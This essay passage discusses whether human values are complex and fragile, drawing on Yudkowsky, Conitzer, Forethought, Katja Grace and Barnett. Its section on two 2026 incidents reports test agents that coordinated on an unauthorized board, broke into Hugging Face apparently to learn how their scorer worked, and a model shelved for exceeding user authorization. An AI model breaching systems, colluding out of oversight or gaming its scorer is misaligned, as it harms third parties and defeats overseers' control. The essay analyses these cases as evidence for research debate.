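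In Yudkowsky's view, value, unlike fact-finding, has no simple core. He therefore predicted on the LessWrong Wiki that a machine trained to do good things on problems A, B and C may do the wrong thing on a very different problem D, whereas skill at answering factual questions should carry over to new kinds of question. Tests that use everyday dilemmas cover only problems like A, B and C. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing how fast factual and moral performance fall as questions become less like the training data, but they would need agreed answers to the unfamiliar moral questions, which often don't exist.

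Conitzer, a computer scientist, thinks the strange questions would be a problem even for an AI that wanted to follow instructions and did not take them too literally. A superintelligence would have options that nobody had thought of, and human concepts would fit them badly. He points out that nobody can give a direct example, since anyone who could describe such an option would already have thought of it. Trespassing is a milder case from history. A landowner in 1800 could say exactly what counted as trespassing, but his idea of it did not settle whether an airplane could fly over his field. Lawyers had to decide what the rule should become, and a model that had learned every opinion held in 1800 could not have found the answer among them.

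Researchers who build these systems disagree about how much weight to give the good record so far. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* lowers, from 5–10% to 1–5%, the estimated risk that training a model purely to predict would produce an agent with its own aims, because larger models have continued to behave like predictors. The main trouble in practice has been misaligned personas, harmful characters that a model slips into. The post calls these the easy version of the problem because people can easily recognize them as bad. A commenter expected them to stay easy, since the characters come from human writing and so think at a human level.

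### Two incidents in 2026

OpenAI's agents knew the right answer but still overstepped their limits. In July 2026, agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

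In September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorized.

The break-in counts against Barnett's expectation that near-future AIs would not fail dramatically on tasks like filling a cauldron. Hundreds of agents pursued something connected with their score at the expense of a company that had no part in the test, which is closer to what the broom did than fluent moral advice is.

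But neither incident by itself shows that human values are complex. "Do not break into other companies' computers" is a short rule that any current model could explain, and an agent could break it just as easily if all of human morality were that simple. Ring and Orseau's imaginary agents already cheated at very simple goals. An authorized scope is usually a list of systems an agent may touch, and people can write one without a theory of what is good. Complexity would matter if the users had forgotten to mention a limit that any person would have taken for granted, but it is not clear from the public reports whether that happened.

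Evidence for complexity would instead be a case where an agent followed its instructions faithfully, but the result was bad because of something its users cared about that neither they nor the agent's training had covered. Evidence for fragility would be a case where such an omission ruined most of what the users wanted, not just some of it.

### Fragility when people are in control

Forethought's researchers make the fullest recent case that good futures are hard to reach. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they ask how good the future would be if humanity survived and prospered, rather than starting from a machine with alien goals. A rich, free and peaceful society might still treat conscious machines as property, or misjudge how many people there should be, and either mistake could lose a large share of the value that was possible. If they are right, a future can lose most of its value with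 ordinary people in charge throughout, a possibility that is easy to miss in Yudkowsky's contrast between human and inhuman goals.

Forethought's *Better Futures* series illustrates the stakes with a calculation. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a future in which it survives is on average 10% as good as it could be. Removing all risk of extinction would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, a gain of 20% × 10% = 2% of the value of the best possible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much.

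The result depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, which reflects the belief that value is fragile. Someone who thinks surviving futures would average 60% of the best gets 12% for preventing extinction and 32% for improving the future, a ratio of less than three. Forethought also asks how likely society is to reach reasonably good conditions, in which most people with power might agree on what is good and pursue it.

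Critics have also disputed the claim that slightly different values would produce almost worthless results. Yudkowsky has suggested that if an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness were changed at random, the value of the result would fall rapidly. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, observed that his examples are quite particular kinds of small difference, since each removes a whole ingredient, such as boredom or consciousness. In 2022 she compared values with human faces. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a face look human, and a person who tried might forget the nose. Programs that learn from photographs include the nose, and the faces they generate are very hard to tell from real ones.

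Her comparison weakens the phone number analogy, because a learned description tends to be slightly wrong everywhere and seldom leaves out a whole part. In the earlier example with pleasure and achievement, slightly wrong weights did little harm, but leaving out a value lost everything. But a face generator only has to produce typical faces. A machine that searched for the picture its model rated as the most human face might well find something grotesque, and the danger in Cross and colleagues' model comes from that kind of search.

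Barnett's later writing challenges a different assumption, that AIs with the wrong values would make the future nearly worthless. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects AIs with goals unlike ours to mostly join human society, not overthrow it. They would campaign for legal rights, take jobs, earn property and trade. Since both sides can gain from trade, he thinks unaligned AIs may well leave people better off on balance. This objection is hard to answer with arguments about values, because Barnett accepts that the machines' values are wrong.

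Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or do 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can make 1 chip or do 2 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it could make 2 chips in the time each repair takes. If the person does 2 repairs for the AI in exchange for 3 chips, she has 3 chips for an hour's work instead of 1, and the AI has 1 more chip than if it had done the repairs itself. Both would choose to keep trading.

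But the person also needs land, food and energy. If the land that supports her could power machines that make 10 more chips an hour, the AI gains more by taking it than by trading with her, and she depends on the law and whoever can enforce it for protection. Barnett's optimism therefore depends on power remaining spread among many people and AIs, with institutions that the most capable machines still have reason to respect. Wei Dai raised much the same condition in 2009, when he said the danger depended on a single AI coming to dominate the future.
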